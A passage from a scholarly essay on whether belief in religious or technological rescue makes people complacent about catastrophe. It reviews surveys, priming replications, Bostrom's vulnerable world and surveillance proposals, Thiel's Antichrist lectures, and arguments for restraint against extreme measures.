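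The convenient timing of these predictions is also suspicious. The technology writer Kevin Kelly noticed that most people who predict an escape from death into machines expect it to happen within their own lifetimes. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, the year he picked. He could still be right, since if such an escape ever becomes possible, it will have to happen in somebody's lifetime. But it is reasonable to wonder whether he would have picked the same year if he had been born in 1920. According to Hughes, Vinge expected self-willed artificial intelligence by 2023. It had not arrived by then, but given Amodei's worries by 2026, the forecast looks more premature than absurd.

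Forecasts that flatter the people who make them also need particular scrutiny. Lueken's followers learned that the fate of the world depended on prayers like theirs. The founder of an AI company may conclude that humanity will be safe only if his own company develops the technology first. Hughes concedes that one person occasionally does matter that much, but this founder would have liked the conclusion whatever the evidence was.

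Finally, prophets often treat disagreement as a sign of wickedness. Hughes observes that millennialists tend to sort everybody into friends and enemies of the coming world, and to feel the most hatred for people who hold a slightly different version of the faith. A forecaster who thinks this way will learn very little from his critics, the people most likely to find his mistakes.

A forecast can include nearly everything that religion promises and still avoid most of these faults. In Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, people could live for about 1,400 years, but he gives no date and no guarantee. Readers on LessWrong who disliked his answer could change one of the assumptions and work out a different answer. They could not check whether superintelligence would cure ageing, so on that point Bostrom was asking for something closer to faith.

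## Does expecting rescue make people less willing to act?

The hope of rescue, religious or not, might make people careless. Émile Torres expects believers to neglect catastrophic risks, since people who are sure that humanity will survive have little reason to protect it. The theologian Gordon Kaufman had the same worry about his fellow Christians. According to Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*, Al Gore, the biologist E. O. Wilson and the journalist Bill Moyers have argued that people who expect Jesus to return have no incentive to look after the environment for later generations.

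Torres's main evidence is Bruce Tonn's 2009 survey, in which most Christians did not believe that humans would become extinct. But Tonn asked what people thought would happen, and a Christian might doubt that humans will become extinct because she expects people to work hard at surviving. Belief in rescue also doesn't by itself imply that people will be less willing to act, because many believers think that God helps people who make an effort. To test whether it has that effect, researchers have to measure both what people expect and what they are willing to do.

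### Five beliefs about the end

The most detailed attempt so far is *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026), by the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues. Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. Billet's team suspected that it also matters who people think will cause the end and what they expect to come afterwards. In six pilot studies with 2,079 students and members of the public in Canada and the United States, they developed a 25-question survey that covers five beliefs: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much the respondent can influence it, and whether it will turn out good or bad.

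After publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis, they then surveyed 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Each person answered the questionnaire and then read about one randomly chosen kind of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological), with about 280 people per kind. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it. *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) lists the extreme actions as spending 10% of American GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order.

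Overall, 28.9% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people take this to mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the destruction of the Earth by something like a comet. Evangelicals and Muslims were the most likely to say that God would cause the end and that it would be good. Every group, including the non-religious, mostly agreed that humans would have a part in it.

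The table shows how each belief was related to people's responses to the risk they had read about.

| Belief about the end | What people who held it more strongly tended to report |
|---|---|
| It will come soon | The risk is more severe; more support for extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | The risk is more severe; more support for extreme action |
| God will cause it | Less support for extreme action |
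| I have some influence over it | More tolerance of the risk; more support for extreme action |
| It will be a good thing | More tolerance of the risk; more support for extreme action |

According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), these five beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. The beliefs can be combined into the single score that best predicts perceived severity. With 15% of the variation explained, someone in the top half on that score would have roughly a 63% chance of also being in the top half on perceived severity, compared with 50% if the beliefs made no difference. That is a substantial link for a survey of attitudes, but there would still be many exceptions.

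Billet's team randomly assigned the risk each person read about but couldn't randomly assign people's beliefs about the end of the world, so the study can't show that those beliefs caused the responses. Something else, such as upbringing or temperament, might have caused both.

### What the survey means for Torres's prediction

The result about divine causes supports Torres. People who think that God will bring about the end were less willing to support extreme measures, which is what we would expect if they thought such measures pointless or presumptuous. The result about timing counts against a common version of the prediction, that people stop caring about the future when they expect the end soon. In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, Billet says these believers "care deeply" and that the content of their beliefs shapes how they want to respond.

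We can't easily tell from the survey whether believers do less overall, because one believer may hold several of these beliefs at once. Suppose an evangelical thinks that the end is near, that God will cause it and that it will be good. Believing that the end is near or that it will be good goes with more support for extreme action, while believing that God will cause it goes with less. Whether she is more or less willing to act than her unbelieving neighbour depends on how strongly she holds each belief and how much each one influences her.

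What counts as action is also a problem. Many people who take pandemics seriously would refuse to overthrow the government to prevent one. Someone who trusts God and rejects martial law may be complacent, or may only be cautious about giving soldiers power over civilians. A question about a modest tax for vaccine research would separate these possibilities much better. The university's announcement therefore goes beyond the evidence when it says that people who see God as in control are less likely to support "preventive measures" in general.

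The choice of measures may also help explain a result that puzzled the researchers, which is that people who think the end will be good support drastic action against global threats. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that neither religious fundamentalism nor conspiratorial thinking explained the team's findings. But somebody who looks forward to a new world may find it easier to accept the overthrow of the old one, whatever she thinks about preventing disasters. Revolutionary movements have often combined a belief in a better world to come with a willingness to tear down the present one. This explanation would be easy to test by analysing the three measures separately. If it is right, people who welcome the end should be keener than others on overthrowing the government, but not on spending money.

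Billet offers a different explanation for why these people tolerate more risk. He told DW that people who believe they have a role in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can put up with threats that distress others. This is plausible, and it would let people tolerate a risk without ignoring it, just as a soldier who believes in his cause may tolerate great danger and still work hard to win.

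Finally, most of the risks in the survey, such as debt crises, supply-chain failures and disinformation, were not risks of human extinction. A Christian might think that God would allow a recession but would never let humanity die out. Her answer about a recession would then be little guide to how she would respond to a threat to the whole species.

### Christ's return and climate policy

Researchers studying the effects of end-times belief have most often looked at climate change. In *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, Barker and Bearce (2013) found that Americans who believe in Christian end-times theology were less likely than others to support policies to limit global warming. They argued that people who think the world has only a short time left see less need for society to plan far ahead, and so see little sense in paying now for benefits that will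 arrive in a century.

Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?* called Barker and Bearce's conclusion absurd but misstated it as the claim that anyone who believes in Jesus's return probably doesn't care about the environment. A group can be less likely than others to support a policy even if most of its members support it.

A better objection is that believing in Christ's return isn't the same as believing he will return soon. Christians have recited a creed that promises his return for more than 1,600 years, and someone who thinks it may be another 10,000 years away has good reason to care about the climate. If a short time horizon explained the finding, people who expect the end soon should be the least willing to act, but Billet's survey found that they were more willing. The two studies asked about different policies, so they don't directly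 contradict each other. But they are easier to reconcile if people are less willing to act because they believe God controls the end, rather than because they believe it is near.

Politics could also explain much of the difference. Dolan (2013), in *Belief In Biblical End-Times Stifling US Climate Change Action*, quotes Barker and Bearce's figure that 76% of Republicans in their 2006 sample said they believed in the Second Coming. Republicans are also more likely to oppose climate policy for secular reasons, such as a dislike of taxes and regulation.

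Suppose, for example, that there are equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and that 80% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats are believers. Suppose also that 30% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats support a climate policy, whether or not they believe. Then about 47% of believers support the policy, compared with 68% of unbelievers. A researcher who ignored politics might blame religion for this gap of about 21 percentage points, even though belief made no difference.

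To separate the effect of belief from that of politics, researchers usually compare believers and unbelievers who have the same politics. A 2022 Pew Research Center survey found that Americans who think they are living in the end times were less worried about climate change than other Americans, but Pew concluded that party affiliation affected opinion about the climate more than religion did. But if belief in God's control of history leads some people to join a party that opposes climate policy, comparing people within each party leaves out that part of belief's effect.

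Politics seems a less serious problem for Billet's study. Political orientation explained less than 6% of the variation in people's beliefs about the end, too little to account for most of the link between those beliefs and their views of the risks. The patterns also remained when the team controlled for conservatism. Politics might still matter more for some risks, since Americans split along party lines much more over climate change than over, say, asteroids.

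Religion may also affect people in two opposite ways. Kimin Eom and colleagues reported in 2021 that religious people were more likely to see humans as stewards of God's creation, a belief associated with more support for protecting the environment. They were also more likely to believe in a God who controls events, which was associated with less support. Because these effects partly cancel out, a study that compares religious people with everybody else may find almost no difference. This may be one reason why *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a recent cross-national study, describes the evidence about end-times belief and climate attitudes as mixed. It mentions research on young American evangelicals who saw the apocalypse as a chance of renewal, not simply as destruction.

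### When people leave illness to God

Surveys about the end of the world mostly measure what people would support. Medicine offers evidence about what people do, because they regularly have to decide whether to protect themselves against disease.

Some orthodox Protestants in the Netherlands refuse vaccines because they think nobody should interfere with God's providence. *What is the problem with vaccines?* places them in a "divine will" category, in which God decides who falls ill and trying to prevent illness seems useless or even sinful. This is the clearest case of people doing less because they trust God. Their refusal also affects others, since an unvaccinated person can pass on an infection.

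Even here, expecting rescue only partly explains why people refuse vaccines. These Protestants hope that God will protect them from disease, but they also trust him to give them strength to bear any disease he sends. Someone who thinks prevention is sinful would refuse a vaccine out of obedience, even if she expected to become ill.

Other religious refusals have even less to do with rescue. Billet points out that some Americans rejected Covid vaccines because they thought they were the Mark of the Beast, a sign in the Book of Revelation that marks people for God's punishment. These people were afraid of what would happen if they accepted the vaccine, so a researcher would be wrong to count them as trusting God to keep them safe.

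Research on cancer suggests a pattern similar to the Dutch case. *How supernatural and scientific beliefs influence individual cancer prevention behaviors*, a study of young Chinese adults, reviews extensive earlier work in which people who were fatalistic about cancer were less likely to look for information, attend screening or take other precautions. This fatalism often accompanies belief in a god who controls human life, though the link varies with the kind and strength of religious belief. But a fatalist may expect to die of cancer whatever she does, and be passive because she has no hope of rescue. Researchers who measure only behaviour cannot distinguish this despair from confidence in being rescued.

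### Reminders of God

Experiments can provide stronger evidence about causes. Researchers can remind some people of God and not others, then compare their willingness to take risks, although they can't control whether people believe in God.

Kupor, Laurin and Levav (2015), in *Anticipating divine protection?*, reported a series of such experiments. In the first, 61 Americans rearranged jumbled words into sentences, then rated how likely they were to do 40 risky things. Half were given some religious words, such as "divine" and "spirit", and this half rated themselves more likely to take the risks. In another experiment, people could earn an extra 25 cents by looking at bright colours that they were told, falsely, might damage their eyes. About 96% of those who had just read a paragraph about God accepted, compared with 84% of the others.

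The researchers thought that reminders of God made people feel protected, and in one experiment people did rate activities such as motorcycling without a helmet as less dangerous after a reminder. The effect depended on the kind of risk. When the team placed advertisements on a social network, mentioning God led more people to click on one for skydiving but fewer to click on one about how to offer bribes. If people don't expect God to protect them when they do wrong, a believer who thinks it is a sin to endanger her neighbours probably won't count on God to save them from her carelessness.

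In *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?*, Gervais and colleagues (2020) repeated the first two experiments with many more people, after consulting the original team. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. A positive number means people took more risk after a reminder of God.

| What people rated | Original effect | Effect in the replication |
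|---|---|---|
| How likely they were to do 40 risky things | 0.57 (61 people) | 0.14 (556 people) |
| How likely they were to take a recreational risk they had already considered | 0.32 (202 people) | −0.11 (548 people) |

Neither new effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. When Gervais's team combined all four experiments, the average effect was 0.17, with a margin of error from −0.08 to 0.42. The result was no different for people who believed in God, the group that should expect his protection. FORRT's *Anticipating Divine Protection?*, a page in a catalogue of replications, lists a second failed replication, from a 2023 review of student replication projects.

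The original results also looked too good, since every experiment succeeded, most of them narrowly. Even if the effect were real and each of eight experiments had a 60% chance of detecting it, all eight would succeed less than 2% of the time. This suggests that some unsuccessful analyses or experiments were never published. However, the replications don't rule out a small effect. The second had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original.

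The psychologist Cindel White, who also worked on Billet's survey, thought the earlier reminders had been too subtle. According to Nautilus' *Thinking About God May Encourage Risk-Taking*, she and her colleagues asked 631 American Christians to describe a risk they were considering in their social life, career or leisure, and to say how likely they were to take it in the next three months. Half of them had to think about God's influence over their lives before answering, and this group was slightly more willing to take the risk. More than 90% of the participants' guesses about the experiment's purpose had nothing to do with religion, so few people seem to have given the answer they thought White wanted.

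York University, where White works, announced that the study had "confirmed" that believers who expect God's protection feel more confident about taking risks. That claim is too strong for a single experiment with a small effect, especially after the earlier failures. One of White's co-authors, Kristin Laurin, also co-wrote the 2015 paper, so a replication by an independent team would be particularly useful. The experiment is still better evidence than the word puzzles, because the participants were believers and knew that they were thinking about God.

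All these experiments concern risks that people choose for themselves. A woman who trusts God to look after her when she goes skydiving may not trust him to prevent a nuclear war, and she has much more to lose by being wrong about the war. She also skydives because she expects to enjoy it, whereas a person who neglects pandemic preparation only saves money and time. The experiments give some reason to think that trust in God can make a danger feel smaller, but very little reason to think that it makes people stop protecting humanity.

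### Faith in technology

If expecting rescue makes people complacent, faith in technology should too. Psychologists have studied that possibility much less, and Billet's questionnaire has no item on whether technology will save humanity. People who think humans will cause the end may or may not also think humans will invent a way out of it.

People sometimes turn to science for the comfort that others find in religion. The psychologist Natalia Zarzeczna describes a 2013 experiment in which non-religious people who were reminded of death expressed a stronger belief in science as the best way to understand the world. In 2010, Bastiaan Rutjens and colleagues reported that people who felt they had lost control put more faith in human progress, much as others in that situation put more faith in God or the government.

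These findings make surveys harder to interpret. Suppose a survey found that people with great faith in technology were unusually anxious about the future. They might have adopted that faith because they were anxious, and might have been even more worried without it, so the survey would not show that their faith had failed to reassure them.

In 2014 Marijn Meijers and Rutjens tested whether faith in progress makes people do less. They found that people behaved in less environmentally friendly ways after reading that science was advancing rapidly and would soon let society control its problems. They argued that the news made the world seem more orderly, so people felt less need to restore order themselves. This closely resembles Torres's prediction, except that scientists take the place of God.

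These studies relied on brief manipulations, as did the experiments about God, whose failed replications are a reason for caution. Even if the result is correct, it concerns small everyday choices. Someone who recycles less because she trusts scientists might still vote to give them more money, and that vote could easily matter more. Faith in technology may therefore move effort from one kind of protection to another, as it did for the young Eliezer Yudkowsky.

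### Saying and doing

Nearly three in ten people in Billet's sample said the world would end in their lifetime, but it is unlikely that three in ten Americans have stopped saving for retirement. People can sincerely agree with a survey statement and then rarely think about it. They may also give an answer because it shows which church or party they belong to.

Some people do act on such beliefs. The American broadcaster Harold Camping predicted that the end would begin on 21 May 2011. Shortly before that date, the economist Ned Augenblick and colleagues offered Camping's followers a choice between money before it and larger sums after it. Raising the later payment made little difference to their choices, which suggested that they did expect the end. Elizabeth Clare Prophet's followers, who moved into shelters in Montana, also sacrificed a great deal for their belief. But these were committed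 members of small groups whose leaders had given them a date. A person who tells a pollster that the end is probably coming within her lifetime may never make a decision that depends on it.

People who accept that the world will end may still try to prevent it, just as a patient who accepts that she will die one day may still take her medicine. In five studies described by PsyPost, the psychologist Uri Lifshin and his colleagues found that people who believe in an immortal soul accept end-of-the-world scenarios more readily than people without a firm belief in one. This makes sense if believers expect the soul's survival to make up for what they would lose. To show that believers are also less willing to prevent the end of the world, the studies would have to test whether participants would make sacrifices to prevent it.

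Unbelievers also do very little about extinction, though most of them don't expect God to prevent it. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, a 2026 study, suggests that people might not give it priority because they think that extra money would reduce the risk only slightly, that nobody knows which measures would work, or that extinction is inevitable in the long run. If these reasons are common, persuading people that no rescuer is coming would not make them act unless they also heard of something useful to do.

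### A better test

To isolate the effect of expecting rescue, a study would have to change how likely people think rescue is without changing how serious they think the danger is. This is easier with technological rescue than with religious rescue. Researchers could give everyone the same description of a possible pandemic, then tell some of them, truthfully, about promising work on drugs that might stop many kinds of virus, and tell the others about the obstacles to that work. Everyone would then decide how much of a real cash payment to keep and how much to give to a group that monitors new diseases. If the people who read about the promising work gave less, that would be direct evidence that expecting rescue reduces effort.

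Expectations of religious rescue are harder to vary, because researchers can't honestly tell people that God has become more likely to intervene. They could instead remind believers of different parts of their own tradition. One group of Christians might read God's promise to Noah, another the command in Deuteronomy to build a parapet around the roof, and a third something neutral. If trust in God's protection makes people passive, readers of the promise should give the least. If people respond mainly to what their religion tells them to do, readers of the command should give the most, even though they are just as sure that God is in control.

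In such a study, researchers should also ask all participants how likely the disaster is without extra effort, how much extra effort would help, and whether they think God or scientists would step in only if ordinary people did their part. Without these questions, researchers could not distinguish a believer who feels less need to act from one who thinks she will be saved only if she acts. They should also measure political views before the experiment starts, and offer participants ordinary measures, such as screening and research, as well as extreme ones.

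It would need a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, about the size that Gervais's team found in their first replication, each group would need about 700 people, or at least 2,100 Christians across the three groups of readers. Finding out whether the texts affect evangelicals differently from Catholics would take several times as many. Even then, the researchers would learn only how people spend a few dollars after reading a page of text. To find out what a lifetime of expecting rescue does, they would have to follow people for years and see whether those who gain or lose that expectation change how much they do.

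## Does a world without rescue justify extreme measures?

People who are sure of rescue may do too little to prevent extinction, but expecting no rescue may lead others to go too far. If nobody else will save humanity, and far more people could live in the future than have ever lived, almost anything that makes extinction less likely might seem justified, including killing people or overthrowing a government.

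### Ten million lives from one part in a billion

The worry starts from a calculation in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He left out space settlement and minds that run on computers, and supposed only that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years. If each of them lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. An act that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save, in expectation,

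10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁷ lives, or ten million.

If the act also killed a million people, by this arithmetic it would still save ten lives for every one it took. Bostrom did not recommend mass murder, and he offered reducing existential risk as a guide for utilitarian concerns, which leaves room for other concerns. But someone who cares only about the total number of lives has no obvious limit on how many people they could justify killing to save more.

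The reasoning resembles the wager of Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that people should live as believers because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs anything they would give up. But a large enough promise can then justify anything. Bostrom made this point himself in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon offers Pascal an enormous amount of happiness in return for his wallet. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying. But however low he puts the chance that the offer is genuine, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make up for it, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

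Most work on existential risk differs from this because the danger may be large. If Ord's estimate of one in six is roughly right, a programme might plausibly cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. That would save about eight million lives in expectation, counting only people now alive.

Small probabilities can be credible when evidence supports them. Wearing a seat belt on one short trip lowers a driver's risk of death by less than one in a million, but crash records show that seat belts work. Nobody has comparable evidence that a particular act lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion, or could even tell whether it lowers or raises the risk. If killing a million people also had a two-in-a-billion chance of starting a war that ended humanity, the arithmetic that seemed to justify the killing would count heavily against it. This problem remains even if the total danger is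 one in six, since one person's act may still change it by only one part in a billion.

The figure of 10¹⁶ lives is doubtful too. Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such estimates are inflated. His first reason is cumulative risk, since surviving this century doesn't secure the later ones. High risk in later centuries would shrink the 10¹⁶ figure just as it shrinks Bostrom's ten million years of worthwhile delay. If every century had a billion people and a one-in-six risk, the one-in-a-billion reduction would be worth about six lives instead of ten million.

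### Bostrom's vulnerable world

An argument for extreme measures doesn't have to rely on tiny probabilities. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers a danger that could be close to certain. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball, which nobody has drawn so far, would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

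To build an atomic bomb, a state needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. He thinks it is plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon regardless of the punishment. Today that would be over 8,000 people, each able to destroy a city. Governments could not keep the method secret for long, and they could hardly confiscate all the world's glass and metal.

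According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably stop states from harming one another, and people's motives vary so widely that a few will want destruction. By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of humanity or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

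Bostrom considers ways to reduce the danger, such as screening laboratory staff, but concludes that only much stronger policing and global governance would protect people against most black balls. In his example of very strong policing, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones, and software analyzes the recordings. When it detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the pictures and may send a drone. Bostrom estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He predicts that if terrorists had already destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

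Nick Bostrom doesn't say anyone should build a global surveillance system. He treats the truth of his vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He says the hypothesis gives people one reason to favour more surveillance and stronger global governance, which they must weigh against other reasons he does not examine. He warns that a surveillance system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for a despot to switch on. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as closer control over equipment that makes DNA.

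The most troubling part of his argument is about timing. A surveillance system would take years to build, but a blogger might explain how to misuse a laboratory's discovery only days after its publication. Governments that wait for clear evidence of the danger may act too late, but acting sooner would mean building instruments of tyranny against a technology that may not exist.

Such a system could do more harm than the disaster it was meant to prevent, since humanity could recover from losing 15% of its people but not from a permanent tyranny. Even preventing extinction might not justify it. If the system removed a 10% risk of extinction but created a 12% risk of permanent tyranny, anyone who thought the two outcomes equally bad should reject it. Bostrom answers that a careful system built in calm times might forestall a worse one built in a panic, and that its designers could require several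 independent bodies to agree before anyone used it. These safeguards might work, but they would have to keep working for as long as the system existed.

### Thiel's Antichrist

The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks people are so afraid of catastrophe that they overlook this second danger. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains power over the world before Christ returns. Vladimir Solovyov in 1900 and Robert Hugh Benson a few years later wrote stories about his takeover of the world, but neither convincingly explained how it happened. In an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution's *Uncommon Knowledge*, Thiel said that nuclear weapons had supplied the missing explanation. He argued that once people believe the alternative is destruction, they will give up far more for "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's First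 Letter to the Thessalonians, than they would have in 1750.

Thiel developed the idea in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want a world government to stop science. This misrepresents Bostrom, who calls a general halt to research a non-starter and wants stronger governance partly so that research can safely continue. Thiel also told his Hoover interviewer that Bostrom's solution involves forcing people to hold less diverse views. Bostrom discusses changing people's motives, but concludes that this would give only very limited protection.

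Thiel's political argument doesn't depend on the theology. *EA as Antichrist*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out part of it. Without growth, people fight over a fixed amount of wealth, and AI seems to be the only likely source of much growth in the near future, so people should accept more risk from new technology. Thiel adds that a government strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would have no rival and leave its subjects nowhere to escape to. He compares it to East Germany without a border to cross.

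The warning about emergency powers is sound, and Bostrom shares it. After a fire at the German parliament in 1933, Hitler's government suspended civil liberties by emergency decree and never restored them. The claim about growth is weaker, because limits on the most dangerous AI systems need not stop other invention, and a catastrophe would damage growth far more than a delay would.

Thiel concludes that people should worry more about the Antichrist than about Armageddon because nobody is worried about the Antichrist. Neglect may be a reason to think more about a danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is greater. Not everyone has neglected this one either, since Bostrom has counted permanent tyranny as an existential risk from the beginning.

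A treaty is also very different from a world state. Governments agreed to restrict the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and no world government followed. Thiel could reply that controlling AI would be much more intrusive, and he told Hoover that somebody might have to monitor every keystroke. That would be true if anyone could build a dangerous system on a laptop. If it took a huge data centre, inspectors could visit a few hundred buildings instead of monitoring everyone's keystrokes. Thiel's warning is therefore most useful when people apply it to a particular proposal and ask how much control the danger requires and who could later take that control away.

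Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, points out that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his companies. This resemblance is a reason to check Thiel's argument, but it doesn't refute it. Lichtenberg's more serious criticism is that if regulators unknowingly serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular regulation is well designed. Like the millennialists Hughes described, Thiel treats people who disagree with him as servants of the enemy.

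His fear of tyranny could also justify extreme measures. Reason reports that he prefers an older anti-communism in which "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse". Someone who thinks almost anything is permissible to stop the Antichrist is reasoning just like someone who thinks the same about stopping extinction.

### When mistrust becomes a need for control

In his essay on "deep atheism", Carlsmith borrows the Chinese terms *yin*, for receiving and letting go, and *yang*, for acting and controlling. A believer who thinks the universe is in good hands can let go, even if she also works hard. Carlsmith calls Yudkowsky's kind of atheism "a call to yang". Yudkowsky's version of Harry Potter says that heroes have nobody else to take final responsibility, so they learn to keep track of everything themselves.

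Carlsmith warns in later essays of the same series, *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, that this attitude can become a drive to control everything. Suppose a woman fears advanced AI because a very powerful agent whose values differ even slightly from hers might create a world she would hate. Other people's values differ from hers too, so she has some reason to fear what they would do with the same power. If she follows this reasoning to the end, she will feel safe only when she controls the future herself.

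Carlsmith doesn't object to all control. Doctors control nature when they cure a disease, and Timothy Treadwell would have lived longer if he had trusted bears less. But Carlsmith thinks people already know other ways to live with those they don't fully trust, including tolerance and the division of power. A consistent deep atheist should find these attractive, because if nobody is reliably good, neither is the person who takes control, and it is safer if others can stop her.

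### Reasons for restraint

Some moral rules apply no matter how much is at stake, like the one that forbids Riedener's Thomist from killing an innocent scientist. An atheist can accept a similar rule because she thinks people have rights that nobody may violate to get a better overall outcome.

Many philosophers find this too strict when billions of lives are at stake. Robert Nozick, who defended strong individual rights, left open whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Extinction seems the obvious case for an exception, but the likelihood that the act would prevent it also matters. A person might agree to kill one innocent man if this would certainly save eight billion people, but refuse if it had only a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them, even though it would save eight lives in expectation. If such a small chance were enough, the rule would protect almost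 nobody, because people can imagine a tiny chance that nearly any killing would prevent extinction.

Yudkowsky gave a reason for restraint that applies even to people who judge acts only by their results. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he argued that evolution has made people prone to believe sincerely that their tribe would be better off if they seized power. He allowed that a mind without this bias might rightly kill one person to save five. But humans know they have the bias, so they should distrust themselves when they conclude that the greater good requires them to break the rules.

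Suppose that killing somebody would be for the best in one in a thousand cases where people consider it, and that people judge each case correctly 99% of the time. Only about 9% of those who conclude that they must kill would be right.

Yudkowsky does support some drastic measures. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he called for an international ban on training the most powerful AI systems, and said that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. Governments that openly enforce an agreement can be challenged before they act, unlike a man who secretly decides to kill a scientist. But bombing a data centre could start a war, and governments can also wrongly believe that they have no choice.

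A person who acts alone may also forget how many others face the same decision. Suppose a hundred scientists could each take some drastic step that would do harm, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that it would help. There is a 63% chance that at least one will go ahead. Bostrom calls this the "unilateralist's curse". In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the government. The article's author thought secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from criticism, but whether or not he was right, a few people made a decision that affected everybody.

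If God won't save humanity, it doesn't follow that one person must. Eight billion people share the responsibility, and some of them know more than that person does. Asking them will sometimes waste time in an emergency, but more often it will reveal that the plan was bad.

### Despair

Other people respond to the same danger by giving up. In 1978 Carl Sagan discussed the idea that nobody had seen any sign of aliens because all technical civilisations soon destroy themselves. He called such despair "quite premature" (quoted in Nielsen 2023), since humans might, for example, be among the first to develop advanced technology. Bostrom likewise says that civilisation is not doomed even if his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, because people could change the conditions that make it vulnerable.

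A high risk of extinction also does not by itself make effort pointless. Lowering the chance of extinction from 90% to 89% saves as many lives in expectation as lowering it from 10% to 9%. Despair would be reasonable only if nothing anyone did could change the odds, and few people who despair have good evidence for that.

Carlsmith remembers a winter gathering, soon after Donald Trump's election, of people who shared many of Yudkowsky's views. He was grateful that the speakers offered no comfort they couldn't support, and said only that "it might not be OK; we don't know". Admitting that we don't know also guards against recklessness, because someone who is sure of disaster thinks she has nothing to lose. Suppose she believes that extinction is 99% certain, and sees a desperate plan with a 5% chance of preventing it and a 95% chance of causing it immediately. She would think the plan raises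 humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 5%. If the real risk was 20%, the plan would cut that chance from 80% to 5%.
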